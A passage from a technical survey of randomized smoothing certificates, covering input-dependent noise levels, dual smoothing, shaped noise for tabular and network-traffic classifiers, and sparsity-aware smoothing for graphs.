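The typical lengths are 1.11 apart, or about three standard deviations, so a base classifier could usually distinguish the defender's two values of σ by the length of the noise. Suppose it returns class A for every point within 28.26 of x and class B for every point farther away. With σ = 0.50 at x, about 94% of the noisy copies get class A, and the usual formula gives a certified radius of 0.78. If the defender uses σ = 0.52 at a point x′ right next to x, about 94% of the copies there get class B, so a tiny change to the input changes the smoothed answer.

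A trained network is unlikely to have a spherical boundary around a particular image, but the certificate uses only p and σ, so it has to hold for every base classifier with that p, including one with such a boundary. A failed proof doesn't mean that an attack exists. The per-input radii above may be correct for many images, but the vote counts are not enough to prove it.

Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) worked out the general case. When the two noise levels are equal, the worst base classifier has a flat boundary, as in the original proof. When they differ, its boundary is a sphere centred on the line through x and x′. For σ = 0.50 at x and 0.52 at x′, the centre is on the other side of x from x′, about 12 times as far from x as x′ is. As the noise levels approach each other, the centre moves to infinity and the sphere flattens into a plane.

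They also derived a limit on how much σ may vary. Let ρ be the noise level at x′ divided by the noise level at x, and suppose ρ is below 1. If

$$\ln\rho^2 + 1 - \rho^2 < \frac{2\ln(1-p)}{d}$$

then p alone cannot certify x′, however close it is to x. A similar condition applies when ρ is above 1. The smallest ratios that the condition permits are close to 1:

| Dataset | p = 0.9 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
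| MNIST | 0.946 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.994 |

On CIFAR-10 with p = 0.9, a defender who uses σ = 0.52 at x therefore cannot certify any point where σ is 0.50, since the ratio is only 0.96. The ratios in the table apply even when x′ is almost identical to x, and points farther away require ratios still closer to 1. On ImageNet, even a 1% difference in noise level is too large.

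Súkeník and colleagues conclude that the original certificates of Alfarra and colleagues and those of *ANCER* lack a valid justification. The same objection applies to any generator that sets the noise from the image, including UCAN's. An input-dependent rule can still have a valid certificate if the proof accounts for how the noise changes between inputs, as the proofs do for some schemes that flip 0s and 1s with different probabilities.

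### Letting σ vary slowly

One way to stay within the limit is to change σ very gradually. Súkeník and colleagues use the average distance D(x) from an input to its 20 nearest training examples and set

$$\sigma(x) = \sigma_b\,e^{\,r(D(x) - m)}$$

where σ_b is a base noise level, m is a typical distance and r controls how fast σ may change. Moving the input by a distance R changes σ by a factor of at most e^(rR). To certify that distance, it is enough to check the largest and smallest values of σ that this allows, because any value in between is easier to certify.

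This rule uses only the data, unlike the methods that optimise σ against the network's outputs. It assumes that an input far from all others is probably also far from a decision boundary and can tolerate more noise. But r has to be very small. The CIFAR-10 experiments used r = 0.01 and m = 5, so an image whose average distance to its neighbours is 10 gets noise only 5% larger than the base level.

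The gains were correspondingly small. The rule gave better certified accuracy than fixed noise at base levels of 0.12 and 0.25, mainly by softening the sudden drop where the radius reaches its maximum, but it was generally worse at 0.50. Accuracy on unaltered images did not change significantly. The rule also did little to reduce the unequal damage between classes. At a base level of 0.50 on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of accuracy across classes was 12.0 percentage points with the rule and 12.2 without it. Súkeník and colleagues suggest that the pixel-space distance between two images is a poor guide to how different their contents are. They could not apply the method to ImageNet because of numerical problems.

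### Storing earlier answers

Alfarra and colleagues repaired their certificate by giving the classifier a memory. It stores each input it has processed, along with its answer and certified region, and compares every new input with the stored ones. If the new region overlaps a stored region that has a different answer, there are two cases:

- If the new input lies inside the stored region, it takes the stored answer, and its own region shrinks to fit inside the stored one.
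- If it lies outside, it keeps its own answer, but its region shrinks until the two no longer overlap.

For example, suppose the memory holds an image x₁ with the answer "cat" and a radius of 1. A new image x₂ arrives at a distance of 0.6, and on its own it would get "dog" with a radius of 0.5. Because x₂ lies inside the stored region, the classifier answers "cat" with a radius of 0.4. If x₂ had arrived first, it would have kept the answer "dog" and its radius of 0.5. x₁ would then have been outside the stored region and kept the answer "cat", but with a radius of only 0.1. The classifier's answer to an image can therefore depend on which images it has seen before.

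The memory and the time needed to search it grow with every input. Sun and colleagues add that inputs cannot be processed in parallel with this method. The extra time was modest on the standard test sets. Finding and certifying an isotropic σ took 1.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 1.6 for fixed noise, and 136 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 110. For the shaped noise of *ANCER*, which uses a similar memory, the times were 2.7 and 147 seconds. The paper recommends the method for offline uses where speed is not critical, and suggests resetting the memory whenever the model changes.

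In Alfarra and colleagues' experiments, no two regions with different answers overlapped, so the repair changed none of the reported results. They attribute this to test images being very far apart compared with the certified radii. However, an attacker's image is a slightly altered copy of a real one, and test sets contain no pairs of images that close together.

In practice, the classifier usually receives the altered image without the original. With fixed noise, a certificate for the original guarantees the right answer on the altered image even if the classifier never sees the original. A memory-based classifier provides this guarantee only after it has stored the original. If the altered image comes first and is misclassified, the memory will retain that wrong answer, and the classifier may give it to the original too. The certified accuracies of memory-based methods are therefore not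 comparable with those of fixed noise, even though both are in the same units.

### Dual randomized smoothing

Sun and colleagues published a method in December 2025 that needs neither a memory nor a slowly changing σ. It chooses σ from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and certifies the choice itself. The underlying theorem concerns a point x around which σ is constant up to a distance R_σ. If the usual certificate for that σ has radius R_c, then the smoothed answer stays the same within

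$$R = \min(R_\sigma, R_c)$$

Within the distance R_σ, the method uses the same noise everywhere and gives the same answers as a classifier with fixed σ, so the usual certificate applies. Sun and colleagues prove the theorem from the fact that, for fixed σ, σΦ⁻¹(p) changes by no more than the distance the input moves. The result is compatible with the limit of Súkeník and colleagues, which concerns pairs of points with different noise levels, because σ is constant within the certified region. Beyond that region, σ may change abruptly and by any amount.

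The remaining task is to find R_σ. Choosing a noise level from a list is itself a classification problem, so a second smoothed classifier, the variance estimator, can solve it. The full procedure for an input x is:

1. Add isotropic noise with a fixed level σ_e to many copies of x, let the estimator vote on the best σ, and compute the certified radius R_σ of that vote.
2. Add noise with the chosen σ to new copies of x, let the main classifier vote on the class, and compute the certified radius R_c.
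3. Return the class with the smaller of the two radii.

The fixed level σ_e is at least as large as the largest σ on the list, because otherwise the cap on R_σ could limit the final radius unnecessarily.

Each of the two certificates may fail because it relies on random samples. If the first fails with probability at most β and the second with probability at most α, the chance that at least one fails is at most α + β, whether or not the failures are independent. To keep the total at the usual 0.1%, Sun and colleagues allow 0.05% for each. This reduces the radius only slightly, from 2.290 to 2.288 when σ = 1 and the top class gets 99% of 100,000 votes.

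To train the estimator, the researchers first certify each training image at every σ on the list, using only 100 noisy copies. They turn the radii into target probabilities proportional to e^R. In one of their examples, radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 at the three noise levels give targets of 0.14, 0.71 and 0.14, so a wrong choice greatly increases the loss. Radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 give targets of 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32, which are close together because any choice would do almost as well. A further term in the loss trains the estimator to give similar answers for different noisy copies of an image, which increases R_σ. Finally, they fine-tune the main classifier on images with noise at the levels the estimator selects.

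### How well dual smoothing works

Sun and colleagues compare dual smoothing with multiscale smoothing, an earlier method that tries several noise levels for each input and keeps the largest one that certifies it. Dual smoothing improved certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, and on ImageNet by 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. These percentages are relative to multiscale smoothing's accuracy. They are not percentage points or gains over fixed noise.

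| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Best fixed σ | Multiscale smoothing | Dual smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0 | 86.6% (σ = 0.25) | 76.5% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 57.0% (σ = 0.25) | 39.2% | 45.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.75 | 38.2% (σ = 0.5) | 28.5% | 34.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.25 | 19.5% (σ = 0.5) | 16.0% | 17.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.0 | 4.9% (σ = 1.0) | 5.3% | 6.7% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 64.4% (σ = 0.5) | 55.8% | 60.6% |
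| ImageNet, 1.0 | 52.4% (σ = 0.5) | 41.0% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet, 1.5 | 34.8% (σ = 0.5) | 30.8% | 33.6% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 24.0% (σ = 1.0) | 25.2% | 17.0% |

If a defender knows which radius matters, a well-chosen fixed σ does better than dual smoothing at every ImageNet radius in the table and at every CIFAR-10 radius up to 1.25. Dual smoothing also had some advantage in this comparison, because its classifier was fine-tuned for the task and the fixed-noise classifier was not.

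Dual smoothing is more useful to a defender who needs guarantees at many radii from a single system. On CIFAR-10, fixed noise with σ = 0.25 certifies nothing at a radius of 1.0. Fixed noise with σ = 1.0 certifies images at large radii, but it classifies only 48.0% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 70.5% for dual smoothing, and its certified accuracy is also lower at every other radius in the table. Fixed noise with σ = 0.5 outperforms dual smoothing at radii up to 1.25 but certifies nothing at 1.75 or beyond, partly because the 10,000 noisy copies used here limit the radius to about 1.6. Using 100,000 copies would raise that limit to 1.9.

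Certifying the choice of σ appears to be the main difficulty. In a test without fine-tuning, Sun and colleagues varied the list of noise levels on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 57.0% with σ = 0.25 alone, 48.4% with a choice between 0.25 and 0.5, 41.3% when they added 1.0, and 35.0% when they also added 0.75. A longer list would not hurt a perfect estimator, but the real one has to identify the best σ from very noisy images, since σ_e is as large as the largest value on the list. An image that is easy to classify with σ = 0.25 may lose its certificate because the estimator cannot choose reliably at σ_e = 1.0.

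Certification took 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, about 60% longer than the 14.1 seconds for fixed noise. Multiscale smoothing took 20.2 seconds on average. Training requires more computation. To find the best noise levels for the ImageNet training images, the researchers ran 128 graphics processors for 42 hours.

The theorem also extends to shaped noise. An estimator could choose from a short list of covariance matrices instead of σ values, and the certified region would be the part of the chosen ellipsoid within R_σ of the input. Sun and colleagues tested only isotropic noise, so it is unclear whether the gains that *ANCER* reported for per-input shapes would hold under this kind of certificate.

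### Shifting the mean of the noise

Anderson and Sojoudi's locally biased smoothing varies the mean of the noise from input to input. As shown earlier, noise symmetric around zero never changes the decisions of a two-class linear classifier. They therefore argue that zero-mean smoothing helps only if a smoother boundary is also more robust, and that it cannot correct a boundary that is already smooth but in the wrong place.

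Suppose the sign of a score g(x) determines the class. Locally biased smoothing replaces the score with

$$g(x) + \gamma\,h(x)\,\|\nabla g(x)\|$$

where h(x) is +1 or −1 and comes from a second classifier, the oracle. To first order, this is the effect of moving the input a distance γ straight towards the class that the oracle prefers. If g is linear, the oracle decides every input within γ of the original boundary, and g decides all the others.

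The oracle needs to be robust itself, or an attacker could fool it instead. Anderson and Sojoudi use a nearest-neighbour classifier, which returns the class of the closest training example and whose robustness is easy to calculate. If the closest example of the predicted class is at distance 3 and the closest example of the other class is at distance 5, no change shorter than 1 can alter the answer, because moving the input by a distance t changes each of these distances by at most t. The training data thus determine the shift directly, without random sampling.

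Suppose g is linear, x lies at a distance m from its boundary, and the oracle agrees with g and cannot change its answer within a distance ρ. The combined answer is then safe within the smaller of ρ and m + γ. In the two-feature example, the average input lies 0.25 from the undefended boundary, so a shift of γ = 0.5 could raise the radius to 0.75 if ρ were at least that large. But the class means differ by only 0.4 in the narrow feature. With plenty of training data, the nearest example of the other class is at most about 0.4 away, which limits the oracle's guarantee to about 0.2. The combined guarantee is therefore smaller than the linear classifier's own 0.25.

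## Tabular and network-traffic data

The pixels in an image all share one brightness scale, but the columns of a table can have different units and scales. Suppose a network connection record contains a byte count, which varies by about 50,000 between connections, and a flag that is either 0 or 1. Noise with σ = 0.5 on both typically changes the byte count by less than one byte, but 16% of the time it pushes a flag of 0 above one half, where it rounds to 1.

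Standardising the features removes differences in units, but it doesn't reflect how hard each feature is for an attacker to change. If a flag is on in 1% of connections, its standard deviation is about 0.1, so turning it on is a change of ten standard deviations. Yet an attacker may need only to set one bit in a packet header. The number of bytes a server sends back may vary widely even though the attacker has no control over it.

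Tabular features also depend on one another. In a well-known set of 1,000 German credit records, loan size and duration have a correlation of 0.62. Equal, independent noise does not reflect this relationship and often produces large loans with implausibly short terms.

### Shaping the perturbations in adversarial training

Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, used such relationships to train neural networks for malware detection, credit decisions and spam detection. Instead of adding random noise, they used a gradient-based attack during training to search for the change that most increases the model's loss. The data determine only how far that change may go in each direction. The experiments therefore test which region of perturbations a defender should train against, and provide only indirect evidence about random noise.

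Ordinary adversarial training allows any change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Erdemir and colleagues replace this with

$$\|\Omega\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

where Ω is a d × d matrix. If Ω is diagonal, feature i can change by at most ε/Ωᵢᵢ. The attack takes repeated gradient steps, and whenever δ leaves the region, it shrinks δ by the factor ε/‖Ωδ‖ to bring it back to the edge. The experiments use p = 2 and several choices of Ω:

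- **Mahalanobis.** ΩᵀΩ is the inverse of the data's covariance matrix, computed either from all the training data or only from the class that the attacker wants to imitate, such as harmless files.
- **Label correlation.** Ωᵢᵢ is inversely proportional to the correlation between feature i and the label, so features that predict the label well may change more.
- **Shapley values.** Ωᵢᵢ is inversely proportional to an estimate of how much feature i contributes to a trained model's output.
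- **Mask.** Only the features that the expected attacks alter may change.

The covariance and label correlations are statistics of the data. The Shapley values also depend on a model, and the mask encodes knowledge of the attack.

The largest experiment used EMBER, a dataset that describes each Windows program with 2,381 features. The attacks added bytes to malicious programs without changing what the programs do. Some added bytes until a known model's score fell below a threshold, while others added either 10,000 copies of one byte or text from a Microsoft licence agreement. These additions affect only three of EMBER's eight groups of features, so the mask confines the training perturbations to those three. The table gives the share of attacks that each network detected. In each row, the researchers chose ε separately for each method so that the training perturbations had about the same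 average ℓ2 length.

| Average length | Uniform | Label correlation | Mahalanobis, harmless files | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.3% | 85.7% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| 6.7 | 86.3% | 88.2% | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| 11 | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 92.9% |
| 18 | 90.2% | 90.5% | 90.7% | 94.8% |
| 25 | 88.4% | 89.7% | 89.0% | 95.8% |

Without adversarial training, the network detected 73%. Both data-based shapes beat uniform perturbations at every length in the table, but the advantage nearly disappeared when each method used its best length. Uniform perturbations then reached 90.2% and Mahalanobis perturbations 90.9%, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. The mask reached 95.8%, so knowing which features the attacker would change improved detection far more than knowing the covariance. Accuracy on unaltered programs was about 95% to 96% throughout.

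The mask had an unusual advantage because the researchers built it from the same attacks they used in the test. They call it the best case for expert knowledge. They also generated the altered programs in advance, against other models, so the attacks did not adapt to each defence.

Classifiers detected 11.1% of altered malicious PDF files after ordinary training, 87.4% after training with uniform perturbations and 92.9% after training with Mahalanobis ones. The attack had altered the files by adding, removing and swapping objects. On the credit data, no shape beat uniform perturbations by more than 2.6 percentage points. These networks classified only 64% to 70% of unaltered applications correctly, and approving everyone would be right for 70% of the full dataset, so the credit results are weak evidence about useful classifiers.

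On the spam data, the best detection rate was 89.6% for uniform perturbations and 93.3% for Mahalanobis ones. Mahalanobis training also did better against attackers with a plain ℓ2 budget, which the linear analysis would not predict. With training perturbations of average length 0.3 and an attack of length 0.5, accuracy was 30.5% for uniform training and 61.8% for Mahalanobis.

How the budgets were matched probably explains part of this result. Shaped and uniform perturbations can have the same average length even when some shaped ones are longer than any uniform one. When Erdemir and colleagues also capped the length of every shaped perturbation, accuracy fell to 47.9%. A little over half of the gain remained, and the paper does not isolate its cause.

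### Certifying a shaped region

Erdemir and colleagues also certified the spam detectors with linear programming, which bounds the network's output over the whole region ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε, and separately with randomized smoothing using Gaussian noise. The table gives the share of spam accounts each method certified, and "Mahalanobis" refers to the covariance of legitimate accounts.

| Training perturbations | Linear program, ball | Linear program, Mahalanobis region | Smoothing, isotropic noise | Smoothing, Mahalanobis noise |
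|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 34.7% | 80.2% | 51.0% | 66.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 43.0% | 81.3% | 61.8% | 90.1% |

The paper concludes that non-uniform bounds give better certification. But switching from a ball to a Mahalanobis region also changes which attacks the certificate covers, so a higher rate may only mean that the new region is easier to certify. Comparing two networks under the same certificate avoids this problem. With the linear program, Mahalanobis training added 8 points for the ball and 1 for the Mahalanobis region. With smoothing, it added 11 points under isotropic noise and 24 under Mahalanobis noise. The largest gain therefore came when training and smoothing used the same shape.

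Their smoothing theorem gives a valid certificate, but its radius is smaller than necessary. The theorem uses quantiles of the length of the noise, while the change of units that produces the ellipsoidal certificate needs only the normal quantile Φ⁻¹(p). For the 31 spam features and p = 0.9, their formula gives a Mahalanobis radius of 0.93 instead of 1.28.

### Fitting noise to the classifier's boundary

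Network traffic is an obvious use for shaped smoothing noise, because its features differ in distribution as well as in units. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BARS*, gave each traffic feature its own noise level. They did not take these levels from the features' statistics. Instead, an optimiser fits them to a trained classifier's decision boundary, using the training data:

1. Draw standard Gaussian noise and multiply its value for each feature i by a weight wᵢ.
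2. Adjust the weights so that misclassified noisy copies move back towards the correct side of the boundary and correctly classified copies move closer to it. A further term in the loss rewards large weights, because otherwise some features would get too little noise.
3. Multiply all the weights by a common factor t, and adjust t to maximise the average certified radius on the training data.

This version, BARS-L, produces the ellipsoidal certificate for Gaussian noise with a separate variance for each feature. A second version, BARS-G, also changes the form of the distribution, so the noise need not be Gaussian.

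Wang and colleagues tested both on three traffic analysers and tuned the size of the isotropic noise with the same search. For the intrusion detector Kitsune, the average radius on one dataset was 0.20 with isotropic noise, 0.34 with BARS-L and 0.42 with BARS-G. On another dataset, the radii were 0.78, 1.03 and 1.31, in the same order. For CADE, which detects unfamiliar kinds of traffic, the average radius was 1.9 to 3.9 times as large with BARS-L as with isotropic noise, depending on the class. For the classifier ACID, it was 15% to 27% larger with BARS-L.

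These radii are averages of the certified region's half-lengths across features, so a region with half-lengths of 1.9 and 0.1 has the same score as a circle of radius 1, although it has less than a fifth of the area. This average favours elongated regions even more than the geometric mean that Hong and colleagues use.

The certificates also have two weaknesses. First, on the datasets with several classes, BARS uses different noise for each class, but a defender doesn't know the class of a new input. If the defender predicts the class and then chooses the noise, an attacker may be able to change both, the same problem as with noise chosen separately for each input. Second, the theorem for BARS-G compares the votes at x under one noise distribution with the votes at x + δ under another that depends on δ, which the defender cannot know. For BARS-L the two distributions are identical, so this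 problem does not arise.

BARS-G's larger radii also depend on an approximation to the Gaussian CDF, which Wang and colleagues used because it is faster. With the exact function, BARS-G's average radius was smaller than that of isotropic smoothing in six of the ten test settings.

Noise from BARS also helped in training. Retraining CADE on noisy copies of harmless traffic reduced its false-positive rate from 3.5% to 2.7% with isotropic noise, 2.2% with BARS-L and 1.9% with BARS-G. A later paper, *Robustness Certification for DNN-Based Network Traffic Classifiers via MARS* (2024), keeps a separate certified radius for each feature and uses more information about the smoothed classifier to enlarge the certified region.

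### Noise only on the features an attacker controls

A defender can also ignore both the data's statistics and the classifier's boundary when deciding where to put the noise, and ask only what the attacker can change. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, a single-author preprint from July, divides traffic features into three groups:

- Directly controllable features are those an attacker can set, such as ports, flags and the sizes of outgoing packets.
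- Indirectly controllable features, such as average flow rates, change only through sustained behaviour.
- Uncontrollable features depend on the other end of the connection or the network, for instance the number of bytes a server returns.

Traffic-aware smoothing adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ only to the features an attacker can directly control. The certified radius is the usual σΦ⁻¹(p), and the guarantee covers only changes confined to those features. If an attacker can even slightly change a feature that was assumed to be outside their direct control, such as average flow rate, the guarantee no longer holds.

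The method depends partly on the data, because Li standardises the features using the training set, which makes the noise proportional to each feature's spread. Li also describes flags as running from 0 to 1, but standardised flags would not have that range, so the size of the noise on a flag is unclear. Discrete noise might suit flags better, but Li leaves that to future work.

The classifiers are two 8-billion-parameter language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B. A template turns each record into text, from which the model predicts the type of traffic. The attacker controls 14 of the 25 features in CIC-IDS-2018, 25 of 82 in HIKARI-2021, and 27 of 83 in RT-IoT2022, which covers traffic from internet-connected devices. By default, Li fine-tunes both models on each clean record and two noisy copies of it, with σ = 0.25.

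Every noisy copy requires running a language model, so each certificate uses only 200 votes. Even if all 200 agree, the radius cannot exceed 1.83σ, or 0.46 for σ = 0.25, which is about half the limit with 100,000 votes. But small radii were enough for most of the tests, and using 1,000 votes raised certified accuracy by at most 4.1 points.

Smoothing was not much use unless the models were trained with noise. On CIC-IDS-2018, switching from training only on clean records to training with noise on the controllable features raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05 from 21% to 76% for LLaMA3 and from 14% to 68% for Qwen3. On HIKARI-2021, the same change raised it from 33% to 82% for LLaMA3 and from 57% to 100% for Qwen3.

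A radius of 0.05 is a weak guarantee if the attacker changes many features at once. On CIC-IDS-2018, it covers changes of only 0.013 per feature when all 14 controllable features change. Li's attacker may change each by 0.05, an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.19. At that radius, certified accuracy was 69% for LLaMA3 and 55% for Qwen3.

### When training noise and certification noise disagree

The main comparison certifies the same model, trained with noise on the controllable features, under two kinds of noise. For LLaMA3 on CIC-IDS-2018, certified accuracy was 76% with noise on the controllable features and 4% with isotropic noise. The isotropic noise disturbed 11 features that had no noise during training, and the smoothed classifier abstained on 68% of inputs instead of 8%. The comparison therefore changes both where the noise is added and whether it matches the noise used in training.

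Li trained other models with isotropic noise to separate the two effects. The table gives certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05, and "controlled" means that noise was added only to the controllable features. The last two columns are for models trained on four noisy copies of each record instead of two.

| Dataset and model | Controlled in both stages | Controlled in training, isotropic in certification | Isotropic in both stages | Controlled, four copies | Isotropic, four copies |
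|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3 | 76% | 4% | 57% | 61% | 45% |
| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3 | 68% | 22% | 64% | 74% | 68% |
| HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3 | 82% | 33% | 99% | 88% | 99% |
| HIKARI-2021, Qwen3 | 100% | 98% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| RT-IoT2022, LLaMA3 | 4% | 5% | 67% | 76% | 58% |
| RT-IoT2022, Qwen3 | 10% | 9% | 60% | 69% | 52% |

With isotropic noise in both stages, the gap on CIC-IDS-2018 shrinks from 72 points to 19 for LLaMA3 and from 46 to 4 for Qwen3. On HIKARI-2021, the isotropic version of LLaMA3 is 17 points ahead. On RT-IoT2022, isotropic noise is well ahead with two copies but behind with four. If each method uses the number of copies that gives it the better result, noise on the controllable features leads by 1 to 19 points in five of the six cases and trails by 11 in the other.

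If an attacker can change only the controllable features, isotropic noise should in principle have no advantage, because its extra noise on the other features only removes information. The reversals therefore come from how well each model learned to classify noisy inputs. Increasing the number of noisy copies from two to four raised LLaMA3's result on RT-IoT2022 from 4% to 76%, a change as large as the headline gap. The same increase lowered its result on CIC-IDS-2018 by 15 points.

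The isotropic columns show results for isotropically trained models, but it is unclear which noise Li used to certify them. Li first reports using isotropic noise, but later describes the same comparison as using noise on the controllable features. The four-copy isotropic results average 70.2%, close to the 70.0% that Li reports elsewhere for these models with noise on the controllable features. If the later description is right, those results compare two kinds of training noise and do not test isotropic certification.

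### Random subsets and other controls

Models might withstand noise on fewer features more easily, whichever features they are. To test this, Li certified the models with noise on random subsets of the same size as the controllable set. On CIC-IDS-2018, the controllable set did better than ten random subsets by an average of 26 and 30 points when the models were trained on controllable-feature noise. But the random subsets include features that had no noise in training, so this test has the same mismatch between training and certification noise as the headline comparison. On RT-IoT2022, where two copies had failed to make the models stable on the controllable features, one random subset did better than the controllable set by 66 points for LLaMA3 and 47 for Qwen3.

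The test is fairer with models trained on isotropic noise, because their training added noise to every feature. For these models, certified accuracy averaged 70.0% for the controllable features and 72.0% for random subsets, although the random subsets were 20 points ahead in one case and 13 behind in another. Certifying the features an attacker can control was therefore no easier on average than certifying random subsets. The choice of features still matters for security, because a certificate for a random subset offers no protection when the attacker changes a feature outside it.

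Li also tried adding a little noise to the non-controllable features, with σ = 0.05 compared with σ = 0.25 on the controllable ones. Certified accuracy changed by at most 2 points compared with adding no noise to them. The ellipsoidal certificate described earlier would then also cover changes to the non-controllable features, up to a fifth as large as those it allows in the controllable ones. This gives some protection if the list of controllable features is wrong.

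Li also smoothed two kinds of decision-tree classifier trained without noise. Noise on the controllable features did better in three of six cases and worse in the other three. With XGBoost, it scored 74% against 3% on RT-IoT2022 but 53% against 73% on CIC-IDS-2018.

Each result in the preprint comes from one fine-tuning run and 120 to 168 test records. Li advises caution about differences below 4 or 5 points, so the 4-point advantage for Qwen3 may be due to chance.

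### Three choices that can vary separately

A defender can fit noise to the statistics of the data, fit it to what the attacker controls, and use the same noise in training and certification. Any of these is possible without the others. Isotropic noise on whitened data fits the data and can be the same in both stages, but it isn't fitted to what the attacker controls. Li's clean-trained models performed badly even with noise on exactly the right features at certification, because they hadn't been trained with noise.

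Of the three, matching training to certification had the largest effect in the traffic experiments. Those experiments give mixed evidence for fitting noise to what the attacker controls, but the mask on EMBER is a strong example from adversarial training. Fitting the region to the data's covariance added less than a point on EMBER at the best training lengths, though it helped more on PDFs and spam.

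None of these traffic and tabular experiments is a clean test of data-aware noise. Such a test would train one classifier with matched noise and another with isotropic noise, certify each with the noise it was trained on, and compare both against the same attacker. The smoothing results on spam come closest, but those networks were trained on optimised perturbations, and the two certificates cover different regions.

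Shaping Gaussian noise has a more basic limit in network traffic, since an attacker can insert extra packets, and no covariance matrix describes an insertion. In *CertTA* (August 2025), Yan, Liu and colleagues proposed smoothing that pads packets, delays them and inserts dummy ones, as an attacker would. They report significantly stronger guarantees than earlier methods across six traffic-analysis models and two datasets. The baselines in their published code include isotropic smoothing and BARS.

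## Graphs and text

Gaussian noise does not suit discrete data. Two people in a social network are either connected or not, and adding 0.3 to a word does not give another word. The defender instead changes entries at random, by flipping 0s and 1s or by replacing words. The attacker is usually limited to changing a set number of entries.

### Flipping edges in a sparse graph

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. A list of 0s and 1s can describe it, with one entry for each possible edge. Suppose 1,000 of a graph's million possible edges exist. If the defender flips every entry with probability 0.01, the noise removes about 10 real edges and adds about 10,000 false ones, so about ten of every eleven edges in the noisy graph are false.

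Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) point out in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* that real graphs have the same problem. In Cora-ML, a network of 2,810 scientific papers linked by citations, each paper has about 6 links, and flipping 1% of the entries in the adjacency matrix adds about 28 random links per paper. A much smaller flip probability would preserve the graph but give only very weak robustness guarantees.

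Their solution, sparsity-aware smoothing, turns a 1 into a 0 with probability p₋ and a 0 into a 1 with probability p₊. In one experiment on Cora-ML's edges, p₋ is 0.4 and p₊ is 0.00002. In the graph with a million possible edges, these values would remove about 400 real edges and add about 20 false ones.

The same idea works for node attributes. Cora-ML records which of 2,879 words appear in each paper's abstract, and the average paper has about 51 of them. Flipping every entry with probability 0.1 removes 5 of these words and adds 283 others. With p₋ = 0.6 and p₊ = 0.01, the noise removes 30 and adds 28, so the number of words barely changes. This noise is data-aware because its probabilities reflect how rare 1s are. However, they don't depend on which words tend to occur together, so the added words are unrelated to the paper's subject.

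### Computing the certificate

Suppose an attacker deletes one word, so that an entry is 1 in the original input x and 0 in the altered input x′. All other entries are the same in both, so the noise affects them in the same way. Only the changed entry can help to distinguish noisy copies of x from noisy copies of x′. With p₋ = 0.6 and p₊ = 0.01, the copies fall into two groups:

| Changed entry in the noisy copy | Share of copies of x | Share of copies of x′ | Likelihood ratio |
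|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 40 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

If the top class gets 90% of the votes at x, the worst case is that these votes come from copies that are rare at x′. The top class then gets the whole first group, which is 40% of the copies of x, and five-sixths of the second group, which is another 50%. At x′, the same copies make up 1% + 82.5% = 83.5% of the total, so the top class still wins. With uniform flips at 0.1, the first group would contain 90% of the copies of x but only 10% of the copies of x′. The worst-case vote at x′ would fall to 10%, and there would be no certificate.

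For an attacker who adds a entries and deletes b, the copies fall into groups according to q, the number of changed entries that differ from x in the noisy copy. Within a group, every copy has the same likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(z \mid x)}{P(z \mid x')} = \left(\frac{p_+}{1-p_-}\right)^{q-b}\left(\frac{p_-}{1-p_+}\right)^{q-a}$$

The procedure adds groups from the highest ratio to the lowest until their total probability at x equals the top class's vote share, then sums the probability of the same copies at x′. In the example, a vote share of 90% is enough to certify three deletions but only one addition.

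There are only a + b + 1 groups, however large the graph is. An earlier method for uniform flips needed up to (d + 1)² groups for d entries. Bojchevski and colleagues matched that method's certified accuracies on ImageNet images with 256 brightness levels, and reduced the time for this part of the calculation from four days to 2.5 milliseconds.

The certificate is valid even though the noise depends on the input. Unlike the flawed certificates for per-input Gaussian noise, this calculation uses the noise that the defender would apply at each input, so the changed entry flips with probability p₋ at x and p₊ at x′. Each entry's flip probability depends only on its own value, so changing one entry does not affect the noise on the others. If the defender set p₊ from the number of edges in each graph, adding one edge would slightly change the noise on the other entries, and they would no longer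 cancel out.

### Results against uniform flips

Bojchevski and colleagues certified a graph neural network, which classifies each node using its own attributes and those of its neighbours. The table gives the average number of attribute changes they could certify per node on Cora-ML.

| Noise on the attributes | Deletions | Additions |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform flips, 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Keep a random 20% of entries, hide the rest | 2.01 | 2.01 |
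| p₋ = 0.6, p₊ = 0.01 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| p₋ = 0.8, p₊ = 0.01 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| p₋ = 0.8, p₊ = 0 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

The uniform baseline is fairly strong, since 0.1 was the highest flip probability that kept accuracy on unaltered data reasonably high. The comparison slightly favours sparsity-aware smoothing, because its figures assume that the attacker only deletes or only adds, whereas the uniform certificate covers any mixture of changes. Even so, the advantage is large. Accuracy on unaltered data differed by at most 2% between the sparsity-aware settings compared, and deleting words at random sometimes raised it, as dropout can.

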